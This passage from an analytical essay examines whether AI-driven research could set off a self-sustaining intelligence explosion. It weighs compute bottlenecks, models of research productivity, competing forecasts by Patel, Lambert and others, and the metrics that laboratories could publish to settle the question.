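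Much then depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they can, they benefit fully from algorithms that reduce the compute each experiment needs. If they must test every idea at close to the size of the leading models, the experiments grow as the models do, and more efficient algorithms help much less. Cunningham and colleagues write that nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

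Compute could also limit research more strictly than Cotra's formula allows. The formula lets labour make up for missing compute to any extent, at a rising price. Here is one that doesn't:

speed of research = 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute)

Nine times the labour then makes research 1.8 times as fast, and no amount of labour can make it more than twice as fast. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate from price changes how well labour can replace compute, but their results were inconclusive.

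METR's finding is some evidence against the stricter formula, which allows the pace of software progress to double at most. If Anthropic's software really advanced three times as fast with only the usual growth in experiment compute, that formula can't be right. But it could still be right if Anthropic also gave its researchers much more compute.

Training time also limits the speed-up, because an improvement feeds back into research only after the laboratory has built it into a new model, tested the model and put it to work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord shows that growth can head towards infinity by a fixed date only if this delay shrinks quickly towards zero. Otherwise, growth can still be faster than exponential. For instance, if a laboratory produces a new model every three months, and the year's four models improve efficiency 2-fold, 4-fold, 8-fold and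 16-fold, the total improvement is 1,024-fold.

Eth and Davidson think better algorithms could shorten training too. This would speed up the loop only if a laboratory used each efficiency gain to train the same model faster rather than to train a larger one. Testing also takes time, and companies that have just postponed models for safety reasons may want to test for longer.

Some of each gain may also fail to carry over to the next round of improvement. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls his view "lossy self-improvement". In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that within a few years models will be better than any person at engineering for large groups of chips. He expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". He thinks good ideas will matter more as engineering becomes less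 of a bottleneck.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models how much such losses could matter. The model uses the ratio of the extra research productivity that comes from better AI to the rate at which research gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, a small gain grows from one round to the next. Suppose AI's potential contribution would put the ratio at 1.5, but human review, failed tests and work that never reaches the next model use up 40% of that contribution. The ratio drops to 0.9, and the gains shrink with each round.

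Losses of this kind are easier to fix than a lack of ideas. In the example, cutting the loss from 40% to 30% would raise the ratio to 1.05. A company could therefore get the ratio above 1 by improving how it reviews and tests AI-written research, without a more capable model.

Burtsev also shows that the industry's ratio can exceed 1 even if no single company's does. If two laboratories each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own work and each gets another 0.4 from the other's discoveries, their combined ratio is 1.1. The secrecy that makes Anthropic's evidence hard to check might therefore slow the loop across the industry.

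### Is AI research like mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has become one of the best-known believers in a strong feedback loop. Early in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within a couple of months. He thinks AI will equal the best human experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 at the latest.

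Patel bases this partly on progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in 88 hours. He argues that the same strengths, great persistence and the ability to combine ideas from neighbouring fields, help in AI research. Models can also practise on AI research because its results can be checked. An automated researcher that worked ten times as fast as a person and never stopped would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week.

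The comparison is a good reply to the claim that AI can't produce original results, but a weaker reply to the shortage of compute. Checking a formal proof often takes little compute, whereas checking a new training method requires training a model, and the method may stop working at a larger scale. Patel could therefore be right about the researchers but wrong about how fast research would go. If labour rose 50-fold with no extra compute, research would be about seven times as fast under Cotra's formula and just under twice as fast under the stricter one.

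There is some evidence that AI is also getting better at choosing what to do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. Choosing well between possible next steps is closer to the judgment Lambert thinks will matter, though it is still easier than inventing a new approach.

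One reader objected that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel answered in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he had argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they can't learn on the job. He called it naive to think that today's models could do all office work. His argument is about AI research, so slow progress in ordinary offices is only weak evidence against it.

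The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that Ege Erdil, a sceptic, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, puts it above 50%. Erdil's estimate would rise from 20% to 50% if he saw evidence four times as likely to appear when an explosion is coming as when one isn't.

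### What would tell the two sides apart?

To tell whether the speed-up feeds on itself, outsiders would have to compare several rounds of development and see how much each new model added to the research behind the next. Another fast year would not show this, because in Burtsev's model, more money, compute or human effort can speed up progress without making the loop self-sustaining. A loop that has just become self-sustaining may also look like ordinary progress for some time.

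The most useful numbers are how fast software efficiency improves inside a laboratory and how fast its research effort grows. Suppose efficiency tripled last year while effort also tripled, and this year efficiency improves ninefold while effort grows 27-fold. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency is improving twice as fast but effort is growing three times as fast, so the return on effort has fallen from 1 to 0.67. The efficiency figures alone would make the feedback loop appear to be getting stronger.

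Measuring research effort now requires data on AI agents as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July statement that the share of its research compute going to internal programming agents had grown 100-fold in six months. They ask companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

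Laboratories could also test the compute bottleneck directly by randomly giving some teams more AI labour and others more compute for experiments. If extra agents help only the teams that have spare compute, Cotra's formula overestimates the speed-up. It would be easier, but less reliable, to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

Training compute may grow more slowly after 2027, which would test across the whole industry whether the speed-up feeds on itself. If it does, it should continue without growth in outside inputs. If progress slows along with compute, AI was mostly helping companies use their new chips. If progress keeps getting faster, the case for a self-sustaining speed-up becomes much stronger, especially if the public ECI, which now rises by 14 to 16 points a year, starts rising by 25 or 30.

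The kind of discovery matters too, because Lambert's view predicts faster engineering and many small improvements, while Patel's allows for AI finding a new training method or network design that people had missed. *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has proposed its perplexity chart as a measure of progress. The chart would be more informative if OpenAI also published how much compute each model used, because a lower perplexity could come from either a better method or a larger training run.
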